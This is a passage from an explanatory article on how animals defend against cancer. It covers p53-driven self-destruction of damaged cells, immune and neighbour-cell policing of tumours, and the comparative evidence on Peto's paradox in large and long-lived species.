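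A mutation in one copy of the p53 gene can also interfere with the protein made from the other copy, because p53 works in groups of four. If half of a cell's p53 is defective, the proteins group at random, and one defective member is enough to disable a group, then only one group in 16 works.

Telomeres, the protective stretches of DNA at the ends of chromosomes, limit how many times a cell can divide. In most human cells they shorten with each division, and when they become too short, the exposed ends set off the same response as broken DNA. Human cells in culture typically reach this limit after about 50 divisions. Fifty doublings could in principle turn one cell into a million billion, far more than a body contains, but the limit can still stop a tumour because many tumour cells die and each new mutant has to multiply again. Most human cancers get past the limit by switching on telomerase,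 an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres.

In tissues that constantly renew themselves, such as blood and the lining of the gut, only stem cells last for long. Most of their descendants specialise, stop dividing and soon die, so any new mutations they carry are lost. Mutant stem cells can disappear in the same way. If a mutant stem cell produces two stem cells in 48% of its divisions and two specialised cells in the other 52%, each division reduces the number of mutant stem cells by 0.04 on average. Faster division then only makes the mutants disappear sooner. Ågren and colleagues note that many tumour-promoting mutations in mammalian blood stem cells make the cells more likely to specialise. Some tissues can also physically push out clumps of cancerous cells.

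### Mice without p53

Mice without p53 develop normally but are prone to tumours by six months of age, as *Mice deficient for p53 are developmentally normal but susceptible to spontaneous tumours* (1992) reported. Tyner and colleagues found that nearly all mice without p53 got cancer and none lived longer than about 10 months, while tumours developed in more than 80% of mice with one working copy of the gene and more than 45% of normal mice.

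Even without p53, a cell needs further changes to become cancerous. Dudgeon, Chan and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of thymic lymphomas in p53 knockout mice*, studied cancers of the thymus, an immune organ. All the tumours had first lost *Pten*, another tumour suppressor, and then increased the activity of genes that drive division.

The timing of tumours also supports the multi-step model. *Timed Somatic Deletion of p53 in Mice Reveals Age-Associated Differences* describes removing p53 from mice at different ages. Tumours typically appeared about seven months after removal in mice that lost p53 at 3 months old, but after only about five months in those that lost it at 6 or 12 months. The older mice had probably already accumulated some of the other changes, although the two older groups contained only 13 and 18 animals.

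Mice with an altered p53 that cannot trigger arrest, senescence or apoptosis do not develop the early tumours typical of mice without p53. The protein therefore appears to suppress tumours in other ways too, perhaps through its effects on metabolism or DNA repair.

### p53 in human cancer

People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome inherit a damaged copy of *TP53*, the human gene for p53, so all their cells start with only one working copy. *Risks of first and subsequent cancers among TP53 mutation carriers* (2016) reports on 286 carriers. Half of the women had developed cancer by age 31 and half of the men by 46, and the risk approached 100% by 70 in both sexes. About 49% of those who had one cancer later developed another.

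A later study of 480 carriers found 23.9 times as many cancers as expected from rates in the general population, according to The ASCO Post's *Cancer Incidence and Patterns in Individuals With Pathogenic/Likely Pathogenic Germline TP53 Variants*. For adrenal cancer, which is very rare in the general population, the ratio was as high as 1,000. With the failure rates in the earlier example, inheriting one failure would increase the risk 10,000-fold. The overall ratio cannot be nearly that high, because cancer is common in the general population and many cancers develop without a *TP53* mutation.

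These figures probably overstate the danger for a typical carrier, because researchers have mostly found carriers through families with many cancers. *Germline TP53 Testing in Breast Cancers* points out this bias. Kast, Rhiem and colleagues (2024) note in *Phenotype analysis of families with TP53 germline variants* that the risk can be low in families that do not meet the usual criteria for the syndrome.

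Most *TP53* mutations in tumours arise during life. Donehower, Soussi and colleagues (2019), in *Integrated Analysis of TP53 Gene and Pathway Alterations*, examined tumours from 10,225 patients with 32 types of cancer and found *TP53* mutations in 3,786 of them (37%). Mutations occurred in more than 90% of ovarian cancers but in less than 5% of tumours of seven other types. More than 91% of the tumours with a mutation had lost both working copies of the gene.

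Tumours with two different *TP53* mutations provide good evidence that selection favours the loss of both working copies of the gene. In 35 of these tumours, Donehower and colleagues could tell whether the two mutations were on the same copy. In 28, the mutations were on different copies, so neither copy was intact, and 27 of these tumours still had both copies. In the other seven, both mutations were on one copy, and six of these tumours had lost the healthy copy.

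A tumour can also suppress p53 without mutating its gene, for example by acquiring extra copies of the gene for MDM2. The 37% figure therefore understates how often this safeguard fails.

### Why self-destruction fails

The main weakness of self-destruction is that it depends on the damaged cell. The mutations that make a cell dangerous occur in the same genome as *TP53*. Once p53 is gone, the cell may neither stop dividing nor kill itself, however many healthy neighbours it has. Immune cells that attack tumours do not have this weakness, because mutations in the tumour do not alter the immune cells' genes. Losing p53 also makes other failures more likely. Donehower and colleagues found that tumours with *TP53* mutations had less stable chromosomes, with more extra copies of oncogenes and more deletions of tumour suppressors.

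When many normal cells die, selection favours cells that resist dying. Suppose 100 cells in a million lack p53, and a dose of radiation kills 90% of normal cells but only 10% of those without p53. The survivors then multiply until there are a million again. After three such rounds, cells without p53 have increased from 0.01% to about 7% of the total, and after a fourth they make up 40%.

Heavy chemotherapy can favour resistant tumour cells in the same way. Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* describes an alternative called adaptive therapy, in which doctors use only enough of a drug to keep the tumour small. Cells sensitive to the drug survive and compete with the resistant ones. In early trials in patients with aggressive prostate cancer, adaptive therapy controlled tumours for at least 34 months, compared with an average of about 13 months under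 standard treatment.

Working p53 can also help a tumour survive treatment. *Cancer Cell Dormancy and Chemotherapy Resistance* reports that some cancer cells use p53 and p21 to stop dividing when a drug damages their DNA. This pause can allow them to repair themselves, as it does in healthy cells.

The response to damage may also weaken in old age, when most cancers appear. *Survival of irradiated recipient mice after transplantation of bone marrow* cites experiments in which radiation activated p53 less in old mice than in young ones and caused less apoptosis in their spleens.

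### The costs of self-destruction

Tyner and colleagues discovered by accident that stronger protection against tumours can shorten life. A failed attempt to alter the p53 gene produced mice with one normal copy and one fragment, and the fragment seemed to make the normal p53 more active. Only 2 of 35 mutant mice developed tumours, both small or localised. Yet the mutants had a median lifespan of 96 weeks, compared with 118 for their normal littermates. By 24 months, the mutants' livers, kidneys and spleens had lost 25–40% of their mass, their bones had thinned and their wounds healed slowly.

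*Balancing DNA repair to prevent ageing and cancer* suggests that excessive self-destruction could cause ageing because apoptosis can use up the stem cells that replace lost tissue, and because senescent cells can accumulate. Senescent cells also release molecules that cause inflammation around them.

The evidence from these mice has some weaknesses. The accident also deleted at least one neighbouring gene, and the researchers could not detect the fragment's protein in the animals' tissues. A second strain with a different p53 mutation showed some of the same early ageing, which supports the researchers' explanation. But in *Survival of irradiated recipient mice after transplantation of bone marrow*, mice from a later colony of the original strain had plenty of fat and no hunched back.

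Extra p53 does not have to shorten life if its activity rises only in response to damage. "Super p53" mice, which have an additional copy of the gene with its normal control sequences, are better protected from cancer and live as long as other mice. Adding an extra copy of the gene for Arf as well raised median lifespan by 16%, according to LabOnline's *Arf, Arf for super-p53*. However, *p53 dosage can impede KrasG12D- and KrasQ61R-mediated tumorigenesis* found that extra p53 significantly reduced the share of mice with tumours driven by one mutation in the growth gene Kras, but not the share with tumours driven by another.

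Stronger self-destruction can also damage fertility. *TP53 copy number expansion* describes male mice with 15 extra copies of the p53 gene linked to an artificial control sequence. They were nearly infertile because most of their developing sperm cells self-destructed. In *Anti‐aging activity of the Ink4/Arf locus*, male mice with the most extra copies of the *Arf* region produced no sperm.

Reduced fertility may be a better explanation than early ageing for why mice have not evolved stronger p53 defences. Tyner and colleagues' mice looked normal until they were a year old, and most wild mice die before then. Tumours late in life and early ageing therefore have little effect on how many offspring a wild mouse leaves, whereas a shortage of sperm reduces that number from the start of breeding. Elephants, by contrast, can breed for decades and have many extra copies of *TP53*.

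## Immune and tissue policing of cancer cells

A cell that has lost p53 may no longer kill itself, but immune cells can still kill it, and its neighbours can push it out of the tissue. Both forms of policing have to distinguish the dangerous cell from healthy ones by what it displays on its surface or how well it competes for space.

### How immune cells inspect other cells

Most cells in the body continually break up samples of their own proteins and display the fragments on their surface. The molecules that hold these fragments are called major histocompatibility complex (MHC) molecules, or HLA in humans.

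T cells check the protein fragments that cells display. While T cells mature in the thymus, the body removes most of those that react to fragments of its normal proteins. The rest ignore healthy cells but may attack a cell that displays something new, such as a piece of a virus or a new fragment produced by a mutation, called a neoantigen.

T cells never detect many of the mutations in cancer cells. Van den Eynden, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, in *Lack of detectable neoantigen depletion signals in the untreated cancer genome*, estimated that only 22% of protein-coding DNA produces fragments that bind well to a set of six common MHC types. A T cell with a matching receptor also has to encounter the fragment and become active. *Mechanisms of immune evasion in breast cancer* describes how T cells usually become active and attack a tumour. Danger signals from the tumour cause inflammation,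 and fast-acting immune cells, including natural killer cells, kill some of the tumour cells. Dendritic cells then carry tumour fragments to a nearby lymph node and present them to T cells, which travel to the tumour and attack it.

A tumour cell could avoid T cells by displaying no fragments, but this would expose it to natural killer cells. MHC on a cell's surface restrains natural killer cells, while signs of stress activate them, so they tend to spare a cell with plenty of MHC and kill a stressed cell with very little. *Viewing Cancer Through the Lens of Corruption* (Bukkuri and Adler, 2021) compares this testing to the way paper wasps enforce honest signals. The markings on a wasp's face indicate its fighting ability, and rivals are more aggressive towards wasps whose markings experimenters have altered.

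Each check covers the other's main weakness, but a tumour cell may still escape both. It can lose only the MHC type that displays its neoantigen, and the remaining types may be enough to restrain natural killer cells.

### Tumours in mice without lymphocytes

Scientists first suggested more than a century ago that the immune system might recognise cancer cells, but many later gave up the idea that it prevents tumours. Their main reason was that nude mice, which they believed had no working T cells, developed no more tumours than normal mice. Researchers later found that nude mice do have some working T cells.

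Vijay Shankaran, Robert Schreiber and colleagues ran a better test in *IFNgamma and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity* (2001). They inactivated the RAG2 gene to produce mice with no working lymphocytes (T cells and the B cells that make antibodies). After an injection of a cancer-causing chemical, 58% of these mice developed tumours, compared with 19% of normal mice, according to Washington University's *FOUR KEY FINDINGS*. Among mice not given the chemical, all 12 that lacked lymphocytes had tumours by 15 months, half of them cancerous, while only 2 of 11 normal mice had tumours, neither of them cancerous. Natural killer cells develop without RAG2, so the experiment removed only one of the two checks.

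Lymphocytes had also changed the tumours they failed to stop. *Cancer immunotherapy in progress* reports that healthy mice rejected 8 of 20 tumours transplanted from mice without lymphocytes, but none from normal mice. Presumably, lymphocytes in the normal mice had already killed the more recognisable cells. Some of the tumours that escaped had low levels of TAP1, a protein that helps supply MHC with fragments. When researchers added TAP1, healthy mice rejected these tumours but mice without lymphocytes did not, so poor display of fragments had been protecting the tumours from lymphocytes.

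### Elimination, equilibrium and escape

Schreiber and colleagues called this process immunoediting and proposed three stages. In elimination, the immune system destroys the tumour. In equilibrium, it stops the tumour from growing without destroying it. In escape, the tumour grows because selection has favoured cells that the immune system cannot recognise or control.

Equilibrium was the hardest stage to demonstrate, because dormant tumours are easy to miss. Some early evidence came from organ transplants. In one case, a donated kidney gave its recipient a fatal melanoma 16 years after the donor's melanoma surgery.

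*Editing cancer with the immune system* (Wylie, 2008) describes an experiment in which Schreiber, Mark Smyth and colleagues produced equilibrium in mice. They injected a low dose of a cancer-causing chemical and excluded the 15–20% of mice that quickly developed tumours. About 200 days later, they gave half of the remaining mice antibodies that disabled T cells and interferon gamma, a molecule that makes tumour cells more visible to lymphocytes. Tumours then grew in about 50% of these mice, but in only a few of those given a control antibody. Some tumours appeared even when the researchers waited up to 400 days before giving the antibodies.

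Two findings suggest that the late tumours grew from cancer cells already present, rather than being new ones that the chemical was still causing. *Lessons from Cancer Immunoediting in Cutaneous Melanoma* notes that the same treatment made no difference in mice that had no lymphocytes to begin with. Cells from the small, stable lumps in the normal mice formed tumours when researchers transplanted them into immune-deficient mice, so the lumps already contained cells capable of causing cancer.

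The researchers also tested mice that had only one working copy of the p53 gene and had not received the chemical. Among those still free of tumours at 750 days, tumours appeared in 6 of 25 after immune suppression and in 1 of 26 controls. This evidence is weaker because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20.

Schreiber doubts that the immune system evolved to fight cancer, because most cancers appear after the reproductive years. Washington University's *Immune system can drive cancers into dormant state* reports the alternative suggestion that the immune system may respond to cancer cells as if they were infected. If attacks on tumours are only a by-product of defence against infection, they did not evolve to reduce selfishness and so are not enforcement in Ågren and colleagues' sense. This is hard to test because the same immune cells fight both infections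 and tumours.

### People with weakened immune systems

Organ recipients usually take drugs that suppress their immune system for the rest of their lives, and they develop cancer roughly twice as often as other people. The increase is especially large for some cancers caused by viruses, so part of the overall increase probably comes from poor control of viruses. *Immunotherapy for head and neck squamous cell carcinoma* reports that people with HIV/AIDS have 2–6 times the usual risk of oropharyngeal cancer, but a virus often causes that cancer too, so poor control of the virus may also explain part of this higher risk.

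Suppressing the immune system may make little difference once a tumour has escaped immune control. Chakravarthy, Pasini and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of recurrent hepatocellular carcinoma under divergent immune selection pressures*, studied liver cancers that had returned after surgery, in 10 transplant recipients taking immunosuppressants and 5 patients with normal immunity. If T cells had still been removing cells with neoantigens, those cells should have become more common in the transplant recipients. They did not, and the researchers concluded that the tumours had escaped before the transplants. With only 15 patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

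### The dispute over untreated human tumours

If T cells kill cells that display neoantigens, surviving tumours should contain fewer neoantigens than expected. Van den Eynden and colleagues looked for this shortage in 8,683 untreated tumours, using silent mutations as a baseline because these do not change a protein and so cannot create neoantigens. For every silent mutation, they found 2.23 protein-changing mutations in DNA that codes for MHC-binding fragments, and 2.58 elsewhere. T cells seemed to have removed about 13% of the mutations they could detect.

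The researchers then simulated the same number of random mutations, matching each real one for the type of DNA change and the letters on either side. The simulated mutations showed an even larger shortage, of 17%, although no immune system had acted on them. This happened because fragments that bind MHC are rich in amino acids whose DNA code often still specifies the same amino acid when its third letter changes. Ultraviolet light and some other causes of mutation often change that letter, which adds silent mutations to these stretches of DNA and makes protein-changing ones look scarce. Correcting for this bias almost eliminated the shortage.

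*Lack of detectable neoantigen depletion in treatment-naïve cancers* (Slagter, Fanchi and colleagues, 2023) compared tumours from 2,345 patients who had a common MHC type with tumours from 2,628 patients without it or any similar type. If T cells remove neoantigens, the first group's tumours should contain fewer of the neoantigens that this type displays. The researchers found no significant difference. They could have detected a loss of at least 9% of the true neoantigens in melanoma and at least 18% in one form of colon cancer, so smaller losses remain possible.

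The best evidence for editing in people comes from following the same patients over time. In *Neoantigen quality predicts immunoediting in survivors of pancreatic cancer*, Łuksza, Sethna and colleagues (2022) studied how 70 tumours from 15 patients evolved over 10 years. Earlier work had found about 12 times as many activated T cells in the original tumours of the rare long-term survivors as in other patients' tumours. When the survivors' cancers returned, the new tumours had fewer neoantigens than other patients' recurrent tumours, despite having had more time to accumulate mutations. The neoantigens least like the body's normal protein fragments were the most depleted. Immunoediting predicts both results, but the study was small and the survivors' cancers may have differed in other ways.

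Researchers also disagree about how to measure immunoediting. He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive assessment of computational methods for cancer immunoediting*, applied four methods to 366 colorectal tumours. The methods classed 78%, 46%, 37% and 5% of the tumours as edited, and all four gave the same result for only three tumours. Whether a given tumour is classed as edited therefore depends mostly on the method.

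Total neoantigen counts may be a poor test of immune surveillance. Even in mouse sarcomas, *Cross-presentation of dead cell-associated antigens shapes the neoantigenic landscape of tumor immunity* found no difference in the total number of strong neoantigens between tumours from normal and immune-deficient mice. T cells may attack only a few of a tumour's neoantigens. A tumour that stops displaying fragments early also gains nothing by losing neoantigens later. The human data are therefore evidence against widespread loss of neoantigens, but not against immune surveillance itself.

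### Policing by neighbouring cells

Ordinary tissue cells can also remove abnormal neighbours. In the mouse pancreas and gut, they squeeze out living cells that have a mutant form of the growth protein Ras, according to *Tumor initiation and early tumorigenesis*. This is one form of cell competition, in which cells less fit than their neighbours die, specialise or leave the tissue.

Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Precancer*, found that cell competition can remove tumours too. They gave mice drinking water containing a chemical found in tobacco smoke. Ten days after the treatment ended, each mouse had hundreds of microscopic tumours in its oesophagus, some with only about 20 cells. Most disappeared over the following months. The tumour cells were not dying or dividing abnormally, and tumours disappeared at the same rate in immune-deficient mice.

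The chemical had also filled the surrounding tissue with mutant clones, which looked normal but competed strongly for space. When the researchers switched on a mutation that made some of these clones more competitive, the tumours disappeared faster. When they used a drug to remove the clones' advantage, fewer tumours disappeared. These effects in both directions are strong evidence that the mutant clones were displacing the tumours.

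In *Precancerous niche remodelling dictates nascent tumour persistence*, Skrupskelyte, Rojo Arias and colleagues (2026) gave a more cautious estimate of the loss, over a third of the initial tumours, and investigated how the others survived. Tumours were more likely to persist if connective-tissue cells had built a supportive scaffold beneath them. About 30% of tumours had a scaffold at ten days, compared with 82% of those present at eight months. When the researchers placed healthy cells on a tumour's scaffold, the cells began to grow like tumour cells.

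The mutant clones in Colom and colleagues' experiment were spreading at the expense of normal cells, so any protection they gave the body was a side effect, much as it was with the shortened P elements that halted their parent transposon in fruit flies. Such clones can also restrain more dangerous mutants. In *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis*, cells with mutant p53 took over most of the mouse oesophagus within a year when the surrounding tissue was normal, but covered only 5.5% when they competed with other mutant clones.

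Nobody knows whether human tissues remove tumours in this way, although they contain many competing mutant cells. Clones favoured by selection cover less than 10% of the oesophagus lining in people in their 20s and up to 80% in those over 60, according to *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*.

Cell competition fails as a defence when the tumour is the stronger competitor. *Cell Competition Drives the Growth of Intestinal Adenomas in Drosophila* reports that tumours in the fly gut eliminate the healthy cells around them, leaving healthy clones at about a quarter of their expected size. Some tumours may have to evolve this advantage. *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals* cites recent work arguing that many tumour mutations mainly hide weaknesses that would otherwise make the cells lose the competition.

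### How tumours escape immune cells

Tumours can avoid T cells by losing MHC genes, or by mutating B2M, a gene for a protein that MHC needs to reach the cell surface. They can also exploit checkpoint receptors on T cells, such as PD-1, which weaken the T cells' attacks and help protect healthy tissue. Many tumour cells display PD-L1, a protein that activates PD-1, so a T cell may recognise a tumour cell and still not kill it.

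The contagious facial tumour of Tasmanian devils spreads when bites transfer living tumour cells, and it has escaped the immune systems of many animals. Ågren and colleagues attribute the spread to the low diversity of the devils' immune genes, which would make the tumour's MHC too similar to a new host's own for T cells to recognise it as foreign. This can't be the whole explanation, because devils reject skin grafts from other devils. The tumour cells also display very little MHC, which hides them from T cells but should expose them to natural killer cells, which evidently fail to stop them.

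An ordinary tumour dies with its host, along with any adaptations it has evolved for escaping the immune system. The contagious facial tumour of Tasmanian devils has outlived the animal it arose in by decades, so selection can keep improving its ability to infect new hosts. The tumour threatens the species, although the devils seem to be evolving resistance.

### Missed cheaters and false alarms

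Checkpoint drugs block PD-1 or CTLA-4, two receptors that restrain T cells. They have worked well against several cancers, including advanced melanoma, but doctors still cannot reliably predict which patients will respond. The drugs also remove the restraint on T cells that can attack healthy tissue, so patients can develop inflammation of the skin, gut, liver or hormone-producing glands. Severe side effects are more common when both receptors are blocked than when only one is.

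This trade-off is hard to avoid because healthy cells vastly outnumber cancerous ones. Suppose a body has 30 trillion cells, of which 1,000 are cancerous. If the immune system kills half of the cancerous cells and one healthy cell in a billion, it kills 500 cancerous cells and 30,000 healthy ones. If a more aggressive response kills 90% of the cancerous cells but also one healthy cell in 10 million, it kills 400 more cancerous cells and almost 3 million more healthy ones.

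The body replaces billions of cells a day, so it could easily absorb the loss of healthy cells killed by mistake if they were scattered at random. But a T cell that reacts to a normal protein fragment can multiply, and its descendants may attack every cell that displays the fragment. In type 1 diabetes, T cells destroy most of the cells that make insulin.

The body faces the same trade-off when it removes T cells in the thymus. Removing more lowers the risk of autoimmune disease but leaves fewer T cells that can recognise neoantigens similar to normal protein fragments.

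### Inside and outside defences compared

A damaged cell can stop dividing or kill itself within hours, before it has any descendants, while T cells usually need days to multiply and reach their target. The immune system did not respond to the microscopic tumours that Colom and colleagues studied.

The p53 system responds to broken DNA anywhere in the genome, whereas T cells can detect a mutation only if it changes a protein fragment displayed on the cell's surface. But immune cells can recognise a dangerous cell after its own damage sensors have failed, and neighbouring cells can displace it without detecting any mutation.

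A cell that destroys itself by mistake is usually the only one lost, though frequent mistakes can use up stem cells. Mistakes by T cells can destroy a whole tissue. But animals already need an immune system to fight infection, so using it against tumours as well may add little to the burden of having one.

As with the safeguards inside a cell, combining self-destruction with immune attack helps most if the two fail independently. If each misses one dangerous cell in 1,000, together they miss one in a million. If a tenth of the faults that stop a cell from destroying itself also disable the immune attack, the two together miss about one in 10,000, or 100 times as many.

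Some failures affect both immune and tissue policing. T cells and natural killer cells kill largely by triggering apoptosis, so a tumour cell that resists apoptosis can be harder for them to kill. Van den Eynden and colleagues list mutations in *CASP8*, a gene involved in apoptosis, among the changes that may explain why some tumours do not respond to checkpoint drugs.

Losing p53 can also weaken the immune response. Cells with damaged DNA can display stress proteins that activate natural killer cells, and senescent cells release inflammatory molecules that attract immune cells. In an experiment published in 2007, researchers grew liver tumours with p53 switched off in mice, then switched it back on. Most of the tumour cells became senescent instead of killing themselves, and immune cells then cleared the tumours. In tumours like these, losing p53 disables a defence inside the cell and removes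 a signal that would attract immune cells to attack it.

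## Peto's paradox: cancer defence in large and long-lived animals

Any dividing cell in an animal's body could become a cheater. A human has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long, but does not have a vastly higher risk of cancer. Biologists call this Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who described it in 1977. In *Peto’s Paradox*, Tollis, Boddy and Maley (2017) take it as a sign that exceptionally strong cancer defences have evolved many times.

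### The expected risk

Suppose that an animal has C cells and that each has a chance p of becoming malignant. A single cell stays healthy with probability 1 − p. If the cells are independent, they all stay healthy with probability (1 − p)^C, so the animal's risk of cancer is

1 − (1 − p)^C

Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, uses the example of a one-in-a-million chance (p) that any given cell becomes cancerous. An animal with 10,000 cells then has a 1% risk of cancer, and one with three million cells has a 95% risk. When the risk is low, it rises almost in proportion to the number of cells. It levels off only once most animals get cancer.

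A longer life raises the risk further. If p is each cell's chance of becoming cancerous per year, an animal with C cells that lives for T years has a risk of 1 − (1 − p)^(CT). If an animal with 10,000 cells has a 1% risk over one year, its risk over 30 years is 26%.

Lifespan has a much stronger effect on cancer risk because most cancers need several mutations. *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) uses Peto's approximation that the underlying risk is proportional to body size times the sixth power of lifespan. By this rule, doubling an animal's size doubles its risk, but doubling its lifespan multiplies the risk by 2⁶, or 64. A human is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse and lives about 30 times as long, so a human's underlying risk should be 1,000 × 30⁶, or more than 700 billion, times a mouse's.

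Elephants weigh about 1,300 times as much as rock hyraxes, their closest living relatives, and live about three times as long. Yet the prevalence of cancer is about 4.5% in both. For the approximation to hold, elephants must be about 1.3 million times less susceptible than hyraxes, after allowing for size and lifespan. (Lynch gives 13 million, apparently because of an arithmetical slip.)

Evolution could close a gap this large with only a few changes. Adding two independent safeguards that each fail in one cell in 10,000 would lower the risk 100 million-fold.

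Within a species, where individuals have roughly the same defences, cancer risk rises with body size. Taller people get more cancer than shorter people, and larger dogs more than smaller ones. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* notes that a model in which cancer requires four mutations can explain the increase with size in dogs.

### What the records of dead animals show

Most of the evidence on other species comes from necropsies (animal autopsies) in zoos. Lynch reviews the early studies, including one from 2015 that covered 36 mammal species and found no link between cancer deaths and either size or lifespan. *Cancer risk across mammals*, published in 2022, found the same in 191 species. A study of 1,060 species of land vertebrates found that larger amphibians had more cancer, but no such trend in the other groups.

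*Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), by Zachary Compton and colleagues, used 16,049 necropsies of 292 species. Larger species had more tumours, benign and malignant combined. For malignant tumours alone, the trend appeared only when the researchers allowed for gestation time. Large species tend to have longer pregnancies, and species with longer pregnancies had less cancer, which had hidden the effect of size.

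The effect was small. In a version of the study with the same title, Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023) reported that the share of animals with any tumour rose by 2.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in body mass. An increase from 30 grams to three tonnes would therefore add about 10 points, although the larger animal has roughly 100,000 times as many cells.

In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (2025), Butler, Baker and colleagues analysed 263 of these species with a different method. Earlier researchers had mostly compared species by the percentage of animals with cancer. Butler and colleagues modelled the number of cancers directly, allowing for the number of necropsies and for shared ancestry. Ancestry matters because four related species that inherited a low cancer rate from one ancestor are closer to one independent observation than to four.

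For malignant tumours in birds and mammals, they found a slope of 0.126, with a 95% interval of 0.029 to 0.221. The model relates the logarithm of the expected number of cancers to the logarithm of body mass, so for a given number of necropsies, cancers increase in proportion to mass^0.126. A species ten times as heavy has 34% more cancers (10^0.126 = 1.34), with an interval of 7% to 66%. A species 1,000 times as heavy has about 2.4 times as many.

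In amphibians and reptiles the slope was 0.403, but Butler and colleagues measured those animals by length. If mass rises with the cube of length, this equals a slope of about 0.134 for mass, close to the figure for birds and mammals.

### Whether the paradox survives

Butler and colleagues defined Peto's paradox as the absence of any link between body size and cancer. They found a link, so they concluded that the paradox is false.

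Simons replied that the paradox is how little cancer increases as the number of cells increases, and that it never required a slope of exactly zero. By Simons's reading, the share of animals with cancer in Butler and colleagues' data rises from about 2.5% to about 7% while body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If every cell had the same risk, that increase in mass would give practically every animal cancer.

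In the letter *Paradoxical indeed* (2025), Compton, Vincze and colleagues made the same objection and pointed out that Butler and colleagues themselves accept that large species get less cancer than expected for their size. Lynch distinguishes a strict version of the paradox, in which size makes no difference to cancer risk, from a relaxed one, in which it makes less difference than expected. The new results count against only the strict version.

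The relaxed version is much closer to Peto's argument, and the slope supports it strongly. If risk per cell were constant and cancer were rare, the slope would be about 1, far above the top of the interval. The lifespan result is even further from the simple prediction. The sixth-power rule implies a slope of 6, but Butler and colleagues estimated −0.21 (interval −0.78 to 0.34) when they added species' maximum lifespan to their model for birds and mammals.

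It is harder to estimate how far cancer rates fall below the expected level, because the formula crudely assumes that every cell has the same risk. *Can Peto's paradox be used as the null hypothesis*, a critical review from 2015, questions this and other assumptions behind the prediction. A better prediction would require the number of cell divisions in each species, the chance of a mutation at each division and the number of mutations needed for each type of cancer, but biologists do not have these figures for most animals.

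Whether cancer rises or falls with body size depends on which animals and which outcome researchers study. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed seven sets of records, treating mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians separately. Larger species had more malignant tumours in mammals and amphibians, but birds and reptiles showed no clear trend. Cancer deaths, however, were slightly less common in larger mammal species.

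Tumours and deaths show opposite trends, perhaps because a large animal can survive a tumour that would kill a small one, and perhaps also because zoos give their largest animals better care. But the trends are not robust. Dujon and colleagues ran 50 trials in which they shuffled the numbers of necropsies among species while keeping each species' percentage of cancers the same. The link between size and malignant tumours in mammals remained significant in 42 trials. The link between size and cancer deaths remained significant in 45 by one measure and 30 by another.

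### What zoo records can miss

Small samples are the most obvious weakness. *Lifetime cancer prevalence and life history traits in mammals* reports no tumours in 13 moose. If 10% of moose died with tumours, a sample of 13 would contain none about a quarter of the time. Later studies required at least 20 animals per species, but at that 10% rate a sample of 20 would contain none 12% of the time.

Zoo animals also differ from wild ones in diet, exercise and exposure to infection. Zoos protect them from predators and hunger, which might raise cancer rates by letting more of them reach old age. However, except in amphibians, most of the tumours in Compton and colleagues' records occurred in animals that died before their species' average lifespan. Old age is therefore unlikely to explain most of the tumours, though other effects of captivity remain possible.

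*Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrate Species Decreases With Gestation Time*, a statement by the American Association for Cancer Research, adds that the records left out infections with cancer-causing viruses and that necropsies can miss blood cancers. The studies also combine cancers that may need different numbers of mutations. The heaviest mammal in the records that Dujon and colleagues reanalysed weighs less than five tonnes, so those records provide no evidence about the largest whales, for which the simple formula predicts the most cancer.

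### Why large bodies favour stronger defences

A stronger defence against cancer can reduce reproduction, as it did in the mice with extra p53 whose developing sperm destroyed themselves. Whether such a defence spreads through a population depends on how many animals it saves from cancer.

Suppose that cancer kills 1% of the animals in a small species before they can breed. A mutation that halves the risk in each cell but reduces the number of offspring by 2% would die out, because it would save only about 0.5% of the animals. In a species with 100 times as many cells and the same risk per cell, cancer would kill 63% of the animals before they could breed. The same mutation would reduce this to 39%, so it would spread easily.

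If each further halving of cancer risk also reduces the number of offspring by 2%, selection stops favouring stronger defences once cancer kills less than about 4% of animals before they breed. This limit is the same for large and small species, so large species would evolve much better protection for each cell but have roughly as much cancer as small ones, which is close to the pattern in zoo records.

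Predators and hunger strengthen the effect of size, because they usually kill small animals such as wild mice before cancer develops. *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* (Erten, Tollis and Kokko, 2025) presents a model in which an animal's lifespan depends on both cancer and outside causes of death, and stronger defences slow its reproduction.

Defences take time to adjust when body size changes. Erten and colleagues modelled the ancestors of birds, which shrank from about 220 kg to less than 1 kg over some 77 million years. At realistic mutation rates, the simulated birds lost defences they no longer needed. But if suitable mutations were rare, they kept defences suited to a much larger animal, which protected them from cancer but reduced their reproduction. Flight could also have preserved strong defences by protecting birds from predators, because an animal likely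 to live longer benefits more from avoiding cancer.

### Lineages that changed size quickly

Butler and colleagues looked for signs of this adjustment by estimating how much body size had changed along each species' line of descent. Among birds and mammals of the same present size, those whose ancestors had changed more in size had fewer malignant tumours. Each doubling of their measure of change was associated with 43% fewer cancers (interval 14% to 64%).

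They estimated that rapid size evolution had reduced the Asian elephant's expected cancer rate by 56%, to that of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. The reduction was only 12% for the long-haired fruit bat, which is more than 30,000 times smaller than the elephant. Allowing for this history raised the slope for body mass from 0.126 to 0.158, as expected if some large species had evolved extra protection.

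A second study, *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025), found this pattern for malignant tumours but not for benign ones. Benign tumours kill less often, so selection against them should be weaker. But the estimates for the two kinds of tumour overlap considerably, so the difference may not be real.

Compton and colleagues objected that the measure ignores the direction of change, so a lineage that shrank quickly would score as highly as one that grew quickly. The shrinking lineage might have inherited strong defences from larger ancestors, while the growing one might not yet have evolved the defences it needed.

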